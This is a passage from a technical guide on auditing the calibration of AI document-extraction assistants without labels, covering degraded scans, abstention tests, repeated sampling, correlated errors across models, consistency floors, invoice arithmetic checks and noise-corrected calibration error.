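Asking the assistant how much worse it will do on damaged pages is not a reliable substitute for testing it. Kim and Moon gave models three example questions with images at a given level of damage and asked how many of 100 similar questions they would answer correctly. They then compared the predicted fall in accuracy with the actual one. The tasks included reading text and chart values, but not reading whole business documents.

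Most open models mispredicted how much their accuracy would drop on degraded scans. Under blur, 24 of 25 predicted a drop of at least 10 points, but 23 predicted too large a drop, often to zero. Kim and Moon compared each model's prediction with a benchmark, the average drop among the other open models. Across blur, compression, covering and noise, the models' predictions were on average 15 points further from the actual drop than the benchmark was.

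Newer commercial models made much better forecasts. Those of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were only 2 and 3 points further off than the benchmark. When resolution was reduced, their forecasts slightly beat the benchmark, but mainly because it fitted these stronger models badly. The forecasts were still off by about 13 and 11 points.

To estimate how much a given level of blur lowers accuracy, an auditor would therefore often do better to measure the drop in other models on public, labelled data than to ask the assistant. For the strongest models, even that estimate could be off by more than 10 points.

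Token probabilities contained some information that the forecasts lacked. For 16 open models, Kim and Moon took each model's fall at lower resolution and removed the part that the other models' average predicted. The remainder had a mean correlation of 0.23 with the model's token probabilities and 0.13 with its forecasts, and only the first was clearly above zero. That correlation is too weak to estimate one system's decline, but it suggests that the auditor should record token probabilities when they are available. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra still returned them in this study, with reasoning switched off.

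### Partly illegible documents

KIE-HVQA, the benchmark introduced in *Seeing is Believing?*, is closer to an auditor's problem. It has 400 test questions on identity cards, receipts, invoices and prescriptions whose answers the researchers partly blurred or covered. They located each answer's characters, damaged some at random, and used several vision-language models to judge which were still visible. The model being tested should copy every readable character, even if damaged, and leave a space for each unreadable one.

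An auditor can apply the last rule without any labels. If the fourth digit of an account number is blacked out, any digit the system puts there is invented, unless the account number also appears elsewhere on the page.

The benchmark measures the similarity between two strings:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer string}}$$

Edit distance is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. Like the character accuracy used to compare repeated samples, it hardly penalises a single wrong digit. The paper calls its overall result "hallucination-free accuracy", but a model can invent content and still score highly.

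GPT-4o averaged 30.2 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.0. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on similar damage reached 52.2 after learning from worked examples and 58.1 after reinforcement learning. Training barely changed its scores on ordinary reading tasks, so it seems a model can learn to leave gaps without getting worse at reading clean text.

The comparison with GPT-4o probably overstates the gain. GPT-4o scored 22.8 on the clear characters and 36.1 on the damaged ones. Damage can't have made the text easier to read, so the untrained models may have lost many points by not listing characters in the expected format. The trained model's training data also included images from WildReceipt, a receipt collection that supplied part of the test. Its lead over GPT-4o was 31 points on those receipts but 14.5 on the synthetic cards.

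KIE-HVQA doesn't measure confidence scores. A model could correctly leave a gap for an unreadable character and still report 0.95 for the whole field. It could also invent a digit and report 0.40, which would at least send the answer to a person for review. An audit needs to record both the text and the score.

### Blank pages, hidden pages and contradictions

In a blank-page test, the auditor replaces the page with an empty image of the same size and asks the same question. Any substantive answer must come from the wording of the question or from patterns learned in training. The answer may be right if it is something common, such as payment within 30 days, but the assistant's confidence in it isn't based on the document. This simple test is worth running because benchmark scores can miss invented text. Li and colleagues give the example of olmOCR 2, which invented text for blank pages while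 its benchmark scores looked normal.

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested something close to this on long documents. They took questions that the documents answered and altered the evidence so that, as far as their checks could tell, no reliable answer remained. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and warned of consequences for wrong answers:

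| What the researchers changed | Cases | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Masked the relevant text or hid whole pages | 354 | 86.4% |
| Altered numbers or distorted table columns | 196 | 71.4% |
| Moved the question to a period the document does not cover | 54 | 64.8% |
| Added a contradictory caption or swapped a unit or currency | 85 | 37.6% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when evidence is plainly absent but try to reconcile evidence that is degraded or contradictory. One model abstained on only 26.2% of questions about single images after the researchers masked or cropped out the relevant part. They suggest that abstention depends on how obvious the gap is. A missing page is obvious, while a partly masked diagram still looks interpretable.

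An assistant that passes the blank-page test could therefore still fail on an invoice with two different totals. The auditor can test this by changing one copy of the total and leaving the other. Changing every copy legibly would create a new correct answer, and the assistant would be right to report it with high confidence. Some operators have a rule for conflicts, such as always using the amount on the payment slip, and the auditor needs to know that rule before counting an answer as a failure.

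How often the models abstained depended heavily on the prompt. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 17.0% of the unanswerable document questions and GPT-5 on 2.0%. The stronger warning raised these rates to 71.2% and 53.5%, while accuracy on the answerable questions fell by less than three points for both models. These models date from 2025, but their sensitivity to wording is a good reason to test the operator's actual prompt rather than the underlying model.

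Asking for a confidence score was about as effective. When Madhusudhan and colleagues had GPT-5 rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and treated 3 or below as an abstention, the abstention rate on unanswerable document questions rose from 2.0% to 58.6%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 62.9% to 61.7%. They chose the cut-off using the test results, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. Still, it shows that an assistant can give a definite answer while reporting low confidence in it, and an auditor who read only the answers would have judged the system far too harshly.

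Auditors also need to measure how often a system abstains on intact pages, since one that always abstains would pass every test with missing evidence. Adding a second model to check the first one's answers raised Claude's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 74.7% to 95.2%, but accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 64.1% to 46.2%. In an invoice office, that would mean a lot of unnecessary manual checking.

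### Questions that do not fit the document

The auditor can also change the question instead of the page. Napolitano, Cagliero and Battiloro (2026), in *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents*, did this with VRD-UQA, a benchmark built from two collections of multi-page documents, mostly scans. Their software finds a name, number, date or other entity in an answerable question and swaps it for another of the same type from the document. The replacement may come from a different element, such as a table or footnote, or from another position or page. A language model then smooths the wording.

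For example, a question about the holidays with the most road deaths in 2009 became "Which timeframe in 2011 had the most people killed while driving?" The new question sounds reasonable and uses terms from the document, but the document doesn't answer it.

Some swapped questions are answerable by accident, so each one needs checking. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 2,176 candidates, and 593 passed. People who reviewed the questions it had judged unanswerable agreed about 97% of the time. An auditor who copies this method can expect to discard most of the questions it generates.

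Napolitano and colleagues tested twelve models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. They showed each model a document a few pages at a time and counted a question as handled correctly only if the model declined to answer at every step. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, handled 59.9% of questions correctly in one collection and 58.1% in the other. OpenAI's o3 handled 23.9% and 16.3% correctly.

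Models score lower on long documents under such a strict measure. If a model correctly declines to answer 95% of the time at each step and its mistakes are independent, it completes ten steps without a false answer only 60% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a product that searches a contract page by page and reports the first answer it finds.

Swaps using an entity from the same page were the hardest to detect. The models also did badly when the swap changed a reference to the document's structure, such as "Figure" to "Table", and did better when it changed a place or a number. Telling the models that a question might have no answer helped, as did giving them the OCR text.

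For an invoice system, the easiest version is to pair a question about one invoice with the page of another, such as "What is the total of invoice 20418?" with invoice 20481. The page contains a plausible total and a nearly matching invoice number, but the system should abstain or point out the mismatch. The auditor can generate thousands of these pairs from the operator's file list, as long as the two invoices in each pair don't mention each other. The VRD-UQA benchmark did not record confidence scores, so its results don't show whether false answers came with lower confidence.

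### Ordinary errors on clean pages

A system can pass all these tests and still be confidently wrong in daily use. The two systems with identical logs of 1,000 answers could both lower their confidence on blurred pages and abstain on blank ones. But the worse system might make its extra errors by mistaking the subtotal for the total on cleanly scanned invoices, and blurring pages would not reveal those errors.

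Kim and Moon's results suggest this is a realistic worry. Nearly all the open models they tested predicted that blur would lower their accuracy, but the models were poor at recognising difficulty that does not look like damage. Given pairs of visual tasks, they correctly predicted which one they would do worse on only 52% of the time, where 50% is chance. In a counting task, 22 of 27 models predicted about the same accuracy for photographs with 21 to 50 objects as for those with 1 to 3, although accuracy fell in every model. A long table of line items may be a similar case, since it can be hard to read correctly without looking damaged.

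Operators can also improve their results on degradation tests without improving the confidence score. Ferdous sensibly recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model, but a filter that rejects every blurred page would give a perfect result on blurred copies without changing results on clean ones. The auditor should ask whether the operator uses such a filter and report separately on the pages it lets through.

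The auditor also can't easily judge whether confidence fell far enough, because that depends on how far accuracy fell, and measuring accuracy takes labels. Without labels, the auditor knows only that accuracy can't have fallen by more than the share of answers that changed. In the 200-invoice example, moderate blur changed 20% of the answers, so accuracy could have fallen by up to 20 points, stayed the same, or risen. A one-point fall in confidence could therefore be about right or far too small.

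### Simulated and real scans

Software can produce thousands of damaged pages in minutes, but real scanners and fax machines damage pages in other ways. In *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both*, Bondarenko and Nikitin (2026) describe how much such differences can matter for a system they built for a competition in answering numerical questions about PDFs. The practice documents were clean, but the final test used low-resolution scans with a diagonal watermark, a change they noticed too late. The share of questions with both the right answer and the right supporting passage fell from 85.3% to 13.6%.

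They then tried to reproduce the failure. They turned the clean practice documents into 72-dpi greyscale images, added a watermark and a running header, and ran the questions again with two ways of reading the page:

| Documents | Answers right using OCR | Answers right using a vision-language model to transcribe |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scans | 24.4% | 75.6% |
| Real test scans | 2.5% | 17.6% |

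The figure was 82.5% on the clean originals, read directly from the PDFs. The simulation therefore correctly predicted that OCR would fail badly. It also predicted that the vision-language model would lose about 7 points, but the loss in the real test was far larger.

Scan quality doesn't explain the whole difference. The test documents were also longer, with about four times as many text blocks, and the questions were different. But simple blurring would never produce some of the real failures. On some nearly empty pages, the vision-language model copied the watermark repeatedly until it reached its output limit.

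Bondarenko and Nikitin did not measure confidence, so their results don't show whether confidence tests transfer from simulated to real damage any better than accuracy tests do. It would be optimistic to assume so. If simulated damage can mislead this much about accuracy, a system that lowers its confidence appropriately on artificially blurred invoices may not do so on crumpled, coffee-stained ones.

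One of their measurements can partly check, without labels, whether simulated scans are realistic. They ran OCR on each set of documents and calculated the share of words in the output that were common ones such as "the" and "of", which drops when the text is garbled. The median was 0.349 for the clean originals, 0.237 for the simulated scans and 0.153 for the real ones. The simulation was clearly too mild, and an auditor could have seen this before running any questions. A matching share would not prove that a simulation is realistic, but a large difference is a good reason to change it.

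Real pairs of clean and degraded versions of the same page are better than simulated damage. Many suppliers send the same invoice as a PDF and on paper, and an auditor can also print any PDF and scan it on the operator's own scanner. The PDF's text layer records the correct characters, so the auditor can check how well the system read them, though not whether it chose the right number from the page.

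## Comparing repeated answers and different models

An auditor can look for errors an assistant makes on clean pages, which tests on damaged pages can't reveal, by getting a second answer to the same question. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, as with the blurred invoices. If they match, both may be right or both may contain the same mistake.

The auditor can get the second answer by asking the same assistant again or by asking a different model. The auditor can also give the assistant's answer to a different model and measure how low a probability that model assigns to it.

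| Comparison | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Repeated answers from the assistant | Permission to run each question several times through the operator's system |
| Answers from other models | The pages, the questions, the assistant's logged answers and access to the other models |
| A second model's "surprise" at the answer | The same, plus token probabilities from the second model for text it did not write |

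None of these comparisons needs the assistant's own token probabilities or weights. The last one usually requires running an open-weight model, because the leading closed models no longer return token probabilities. An auditor who runs it on their own computer also avoids sending confidential invoices to another company.

### Repeated answers set a ceiling on accuracy

Suppose the auditor asks each question $k$ times and records $C$, the share of the answers that match the most common one. If a question has only one right answer, the share of right answers can't exceed $C$. The mean of $C$ over all questions is therefore an upper limit on accuracy, and the auditor can compute it without labels. If the assistant's mean confidence over these runs is 0.95 and the mean of $C$ is 0.88, its confidence is too high by at least 0.07 on average.

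The auditor first has to put the answers in a common format, so that "1284.5" and "1,284.50" count as a match. The runs also need some randomness, because if the system always picks the most likely token, or returns a stored response to a repeated question, every run matches and the ceiling is 100%.

Actual accuracy can be far below the ceiling. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples from three sizes of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course had drawn the samples, 50 per question. The questions came from GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition. On GPQA, the largest model had a mean $C$ of 0.89, but its most common answer was right only 48% of the time.

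The largest model reached an agreement of at least 0.8 on 77% of its GPQA results, but 48% of those were wrong (95% interval 40% to 56%). Trusting just these high-agreement answers would have raised the share of correct ones only slightly, from 48% to 52%. On the same questions, GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate overall, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

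Some of this agreement came from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50% to 29%, though with wide margins of error. That shouldn't affect an invoice total, which has no lettered options. But many errors also persisted across different prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran them, although each wrote their own prompt. A few of those questions may have had wrong answer keys.

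The 48% figure comes from very hard text questions and cannot be used to estimate the error rate on invoices. However, one of the earlier studies of field extraction found that repeated errors also occur in document work.

### Different models often give the same wrong answer

Asking a different model should help if it makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% on the larger one. Random picks among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

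Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of the excess agreement on wrong answers may come from how the questions were written. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because the grader marked shared mistakes as correct.

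Ding found a similar overlap between newer models from different companies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. Given how often each model favours each letter, about 5 matches would be expected by chance.

Voting across models also helps less when the models make the same errors. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905.

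The vote still did better than 11 of the 15 models, whose average was 0.746, so it was a reasonable choice for anyone who didn't know which model was best. But if the models had made their errors independently, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group collectively "knows" the answers. That inference is weak, because at least one of 15 models choosing options at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

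*Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of using a second model to predict how people had scored machine transcriptions of 1,000 real PDF pages. The second model either transcribed the page itself, so that software could compare the two texts, or looked at the page and judged the first transcription. Comparing transcriptions worked better overall, with F1 scores of 48 to 51 out of 100, against 36 to 40 for judging.

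Most of that advantage came from poorer transcriptions. With GPT-4o as the second model, comparison scored 65 on the worst group of pages and judging scored 48. On the best group, judging scored 72 and comparison scored 57. An auditor could therefore use comparison to find bad pages, but should be more cautious about using it to confirm good ones.

The entropy formula printed in the paper doesn't work as described. It gives 1.099, its highest possible value, for three identical readings, and 1.096 when one of the three differs. For invoice amounts, an auditor can instead check whether the numbers are equal.

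A low rate of disagreement is as ambiguous as a high approval rate from an AI judge. If a second model disagrees with 80 of the 800 high-confidence answers in the 1,000-question example, those 80 could be all the errors, as in the tolerable system. They could also be only a third of the errors, as in the bad system, if the second model makes the same 160 other errors, perhaps by also mistaking the subtotal for the total.

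Disagreement is more useful for checking whether the assistant is less confident when it is wrong. If the second model disagrees with 10% of the answers at confidence 0.95 and 35% of those at 0.60, the low scores probably go with errors. The pattern isn't conclusive, because the second model might be failing on hard pages that the assistant reads correctly but with less confidence.

### Cross-model perplexity

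Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a cheaper comparison. A second model, the verifier, processes the question and the assistant's answer in a single pass, without writing anything. For each token of the answer, this gives the probability $q_t$ that the verifier would have written that token next. For an answer of $T$ tokens, cross-model perplexity is

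$$\mathrm{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q_t\right)$$

This is the inverse of the token-probability score described earlier, with another model supplying the probabilities. Its lowest value is 1, which occurs when the verifier gives every token a probability of 1.

Suppose the assistant misreads 1,284.50 as 1,234.50 in a five-token answer. If the verifier assigns a probability of 0.01 to the misread token and 0.99 to each of the others, cross-model perplexity is 2.5, compared with 1.01 if all five tokens had a probability of 0.99. The same error in a 20-token answer would give a perplexity of only 1.27, so an auditor checking longer fields might do better to record the lowest token probability.

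Cross-model entropy comes from the same pass. It is the verifier's entropy over all possible tokens $v$, averaged over the positions in the answer, whichever tokens the assistant wrote there:

$$\mathrm{CME} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} q_t(v)\log q_t(v)$$

Gorbett and Jana tested both measures on text questions, using seven open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy. The largest gain came when Qwen 7B checked OLMo 7B's answers. Cross-model perplexity reached 0.896, while OLMo's own entropy was no better than chance, at 0.503.

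The results on other tasks were less favourable. The table covers the pairs in which the verifier was more accurate than the answering model by more than five percentage points:

| Mean AUROC | MMLU | TriviaQA with a passage | TriviaQA without | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering model's own entropy | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
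| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Whether the two models' answers match | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

TriviaQA with a passage is the closest of these to document work, because the model has to find the answer in a given text. On that task, cross-model perplexity did worse than the answering model's own entropy. Having the verifier answer the question and checking whether the two answers matched was the best of the four signals on every task. Gorbett and Jana prefer the single pass because generating a second answer takes more compute. An invoice total is only a few tokens long, so an auditor would save little with the single pass and might as well compare answers.

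Asking the verifier directly whether the answer was true performed close to chance on three of the four tasks. Cross-model perplexity also fails when the verifier lacks the same knowledge as the answering model. When Qwen 7B checked Mistral 7B's answers on TriviaQA with a passage, the AUROC was 0.42, so wrong answers tended to get slightly lower perplexity than right ones.

### Why a smudged digit misleads several readers

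Two models that read the same scan can make the same mistake, so their answers aren't independent. If a smudge closes the gaps in a 3, the digit looks like an 8 to any model or person. The models may also share processing steps. If the operator's system shrinks the image or runs OCR before passing the document on, none of the models receives the information lost in that step.

Language patterns can then push the models towards the same guess. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, compared five open-weight vision-language models with traditional OCR on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When the researchers altered characters in a controlled way, every vision-language model strayed further from the displayed text than traditional OCR did. On an invoice, such a model might replace a smudged digit with one that makes a more typical price, and models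 trained on similar text are likely to be biased towards the same prices. A traditional OCR engine may therefore provide a better second reading than another vision-language model, though the smudge affects it too.

A small calculation shows how strongly a shared cause can align errors. Suppose 5% of totals are smudged. Each of two models misreads 80% of the smudged totals and 1% of the clean ones, and neither has any influence on the other. Each model's error rate is

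$$0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 4.95\%$$

If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.25% of invoices. The actual figure is

$$0.05 \times 0.80^2 + 0.95 \times 0.01^2 = 3.2\%$$

which is 13 times as high. If the smudged digit resembles one other digit in particular, the two wrong answers will usually match as well.

### Calculating false agreement

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies the simplest version of this problem, in which two models judge the same claims. False agreement means that both models accept the same false claim.

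Take only the false claims. Let $E_1$ be 1 when the first model accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define $E_2$ the same way for the second model. Their averages are the error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. The product $E_1E_2$ is 1 only when both models are wrong, so its average is the false agreement rate, FA. The covariance of the two errors is therefore $\mathrm{FA} - p_1p_2$. Their correlation $\rho$ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$ and $\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$. Rearranging gives

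$$\mathrm{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The error rates also limit false agreement. It is at most the smaller of $p_1$ and $p_2$, because the models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. It is at least $p_1+p_2-1$, which matters only when the error rates add up to more than 100%.

With error rates of 10% and 5%, the square root is 0.065:

| Correlation between errors | False agreement | Better model's errors that disagreement exposes |
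|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 57% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | None |

The correlation between the two models' errors can't exceed 0.69 here, because the weaker model makes twice as many errors as the better one, so at least half of its errors are on claims the better model gets right. At a correlation of 0.69, the weaker model catches none of the false claims the better one misses, even though its 90% accuracy on false claims would make it look like a good checker.

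An auditor can use this formula to understand how $p_1$, $p_2$ and $\rho$ affect the result, but not to calculate the result, because estimating any of the three requires labels.

### The consistency floor

An auditor can measure part of the false agreement without labels. The auditor gives each model two complementary claims, one at a time, such as "The total is above 500" and "The total is 500 or less." Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both has made an error, whatever the invoice total is. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues call the share of pairs on which this happens the consistency floor.

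In an example with 100 pairs, each containing one true and one false claim, two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so the consistency floor is 6%. The auditor can certify these 6 shared errors without knowing which claim in each pair is false. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which the auditor can't distinguish from both models being right.

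To prove that the floor never exceeds false agreement, consider what can happen on one pair:

- If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the false one together, whichever it is.
- If they have exactly one accepted claim in common, this is a false agreement if that claim is false, and not otherwise.
- If they have no accepted claim in common, there is no false agreement.

Every pair of the first kind counts and none of the third kind does. Writing CF for the consistency floor and $U$ for the share of pairs on which the models have at least one accepted claim in common,

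$$\mathrm{CF} \le \mathrm{FA} \le U$$

Neither limit can be tightened without labels or further assumptions. The models' verdicts would be the same whether the single shared claims were all true, which puts false agreement at the lower limit, or all false, which puts it at the upper limit, $U$. The same obstacle underlies Wang's impossibility theorem. The upper limit is rarely useful, since two good models will share an accepted claim on nearly every pair.

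Complementary claims can also test confidence. If a model gives each claim a probability of being true, those probabilities should average 0.5 over all the pairs, because exactly half the claims are true. An average of 0.56 would mean the expected calibration error (ECE) is at least 0.06 on these claims.

### Results from 15 models

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight language models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on statements of fact, reading passages and film reviews. They calculated the consistency floor on four of their five datasets. The floor calculated from the models' ordinary answers certified 71% to 98% of the false agreement, depending on the dataset.

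Much of that success came from the models' tendency to answer yes to everything. Gorbett and colleagues then raised the threshold for a yes so that each model accepted as many claims as a probe trained on its internal activity. With that threshold, the floor certified 30% to 78% of the false agreement. On the three harder datasets, the typical pair of models accepted the false claim in 8% to 37% of the cases where they agreed on a claim, and the floor could certify only 2% to 11%.

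Probes had false agreement on 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' own answers, because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. They were also harder to certify, because a probe trained on both claims of each pair rarely contradicts itself. On one dataset, the floor certified only 5% of the false agreement between probes.

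Choosing models from different families didn't help much either. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. Rates of false agreement for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%. So if an operator says that another company's model checks every answer, that gives the auditor little evidence that the check is independent.

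None of the claims came from scanned documents, where models can misread numbers, a kind of error the floor can't certify. Suppose a fold in the page hides the first digit of 1,284.50, and both models read 284.50. Each rejects "The total is above 500" and accepts "The total is 500 or less." Both are wrong, but neither contradicts itself. A model that reads the number first and then compares it with 500 will nearly always be consistent, so the floor for invoice totals will probably be close to zero even if misreadings are common.

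The auditor also has to word the pairs carefully. "Above 500" and "below 500" are both false if the total is exactly 500. If an invoice shows 480 before tax and 576 after, a model could reasonably accept both "above 500" and "500 or less", and the auditor would wrongly certify an error.

### Figures that must add up

Many business documents contain a better consistency check than any the auditor could write. The invoice used earlier lists goods at 1,070.42 and tax at 214.08, so its total must be 1,284.50. If the assistant extracts the first two amounts correctly but reads the total as 1,234.50, the amounts don't add up. This check catches some errors that comparing models would miss, such as when two models consistently give the same wrong total.

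Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, built a set of such checks for invoices and receipts. The checks use equations linking 53 fields, such as line items that sum to a subtotal. Software fills in any values it can work out from the others, then tests the equations, skipping any that still have a missing value. An assistant that leaves the tax field blank may therefore avoid the check.

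The checks allow a difference of 0.5% for rounding. On a total of 1,284.50 that is 6.42, so a system that misread the total as 1,281.50 would pass. An auditor checking a single sum could use a tolerance of a few cents. Hemmer and colleagues also require each extracted value to appear in the OCR text. This catches invented amounts, but it also rejects a correct answer if the OCR engine misread the value.

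Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, used the same idea on 1,054 pages of budget documents from the Indian state of Karnataka, for which they had no correct answers. They converted the PDF pages to images and had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the tables. Of 2,311 checks, 1,952 passed (84%). The totals for the two kinds of check are:

| Check | Number | Passed |
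|---|---|---|
| Entries sum to the printed total | 1,634 | 80% |
| The same total matches in two tables | 677 | 96% |

A sum fails if any of its entries is wrong, so its lower pass rate is expected. Each failure comes with a page and a row, so a reviewer knows where to look. These were digital documents, and sums from scans would probably fail more often.

The share of consistency checks an extractor passes can differ from the share of fields it gets right. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) reports an extractor that got 94% of fields right and passed 93% of its consistency checks. One of those checks adds the net amount, tax and rounding and compares the result with the gross amount. If errors had been spread evenly and independently over the fields, all four amounts would have been right on only 78% of invoices. The errors may have been concentrated in fields that no equation covers,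 such as item descriptions. If the errors in another set of documents fell mostly on the amounts, the pass rate could be well below the accuracy.

Some errors in the amounts also pass the sum check. If the assistant opens the wrong invoice, that invoice's figures will still add up. If the assistant calculates the total from the other two amounts instead of reading it, the check will always pass, so passing is no evidence that the assistant read the total.

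### When the document itself is wrong

A failed check doesn't always mean the assistant made an error. Hemmer and colleagues corrected the labels of two public receipt collections by hand, and 3.5% of the documents in one and 4.5% in the other still failed. The most common cause was software confusing decimal points with thousands separators. The next most common was documents that didn't fit the equations, such as those that gave a discount only as a percentage, followed by unreadable values. A few receipts had incorrect sums printed on them.

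Suppose the goods and tax on the invoice add up to 1,284.50, but the printed total is 1,294.50. An assistant that copies the printed total fails the check, while one that silently changes it to 1,284.50 passes. The right answer depends on whether the operator wants the amount the supplier billed or the amount it was owed. An auditor who treats every failure as an error would penalise the assistant that read the page correctly.

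Over many documents, the auditor can allow for invoices that would fail the checks even with perfect extraction. Suppose 120 of 1,000 invoices fail, and about 4.5% would have failed anyway. That accounts for at most 45 of the failures, so at least 75 invoices contain an extraction error. This estimate assumes that the 4.5% rate, which was measured on public receipts, also holds for this operator's suppliers. If some of the invoices have a reliable text layer, the auditor can get a more relevant rate by running the same checks on the amounts stored there.

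The auditor can then check whether the assistant was less confident on the invoices that failed. Suppose its mean confidence in the amounts was 0.95 on the 880 that passed and 0.94 on the 120 that failed. Its confidence was then barely lower on the failed group, which includes at least 75 invoices with errors. That is evidence of poor ranking, but it doesn't prove poor calibration. Errors are concentrated in the failed group, so even a well-calibrated system can look overconfident there.

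Operators often run these checks themselves and send every failure to a person. The auditor should then ask for the extracted values from before the checks, because every answer in the database will have passed them.

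## Correcting for unreliable labels and using a reference model

To measure calibration, an auditor needs an accuracy rate for each level of confidence. Arithmetic checks and comparisons between models don't provide these rates, but human or AI judges can mark every answer as correct or incorrect. The judges will make some mistakes. If the auditor knows how often they accept wrong answers and reject correct ones, a short calculation can correct the accuracy rates.

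### Checkers who accept too much

In the bad system from the 1,000-question example, 800 answers have a confidence of 0.95, and 560 of them (70%) are right. Suppose the checkers accept every right answer but also 80% of the wrong ones, perhaps because they only check that the number appears somewhere on the page. They accept 560 right answers and 192 wrong ones, or 94% of the 800. The auditor compares this with the confidence of 0.95 and concludes that the scores are almost perfectly calibrated.

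Let $p$ be the true share of right answers, $b$ the share of right answers that the checkers accept, and $a$ the share of wrong answers that they accept, called the false-acceptance rate. The overall share they accept is

$$q = bp + a(1-p) = a + (b-a)\,p$$

and rearranging gives

$$p = \frac{q-a}{b-a}$$

In this case, $(0.94 - 0.80)/(1.00 - 0.80) = 0.70$, which is the true accuracy.

The same checkers would mislead the auditor even more about the full set of 1,000 answers, which includes 200 at a confidence of 0.60:

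| | 90% accuracy at 0.95 | 70% accuracy at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at 0.95 / at 0.60 | 98% / 92% | 94% / 92% |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) from raw verdicts | 0.088 | 0.072 |
| ECE after correction | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The raw verdicts make the worse system look better calibrated. Most of the raw ECE comes from answers scored 0.60, even though that score is exactly right for them.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by $b-a = 0.2$ multiplies every error in the acceptance rate by five. With 800 verdicts, the 95% margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points on the acceptance rate and therefore about 8 points on the corrected accuracy. Reliable labels on the same 800 answers would give a margin of about 3 points. The result also depends heavily on the false-acceptance rate. An auditor who assumed a rate of 70% instead of 80% would calculate an accuracy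 of 80%.

### Noise-corrected ECE

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) extends this correction to ECE with several checkers. The method applies to any yes-or-no prediction, including whether a document assistant's answer is right, with the assistant's confidence score as the stated probability.

The method first replaces each verdict with a corrected label. If $A_j$ is 1 when checker $j$ accepts the answer and 0 when the checker rejects it, the corrected label is

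$$U_j = \frac{A_j - a_j}{b_j - a_j}$$

With the lenient checkers above, an accepted answer gets a label of 1 and a rejected one gets −4. These labels make little sense for a single answer, but their average over the 800 answers is $0.94 \times 1 + 0.06 \times (-4) = 0.70$.

The next step combines the corrected labels from all the checkers into a weighted average $U$ for each answer, preferably giving more weight to the checkers whose corrected labels vary least. The last step is the usual ECE calculation, with the mean corrected label in each confidence band taking the place of accuracy:

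$$\text{NC-ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\bar U(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

This requires each checker's two acceptance rates, which an auditor without ground truth usually doesn't have.

### Why one checker is not enough

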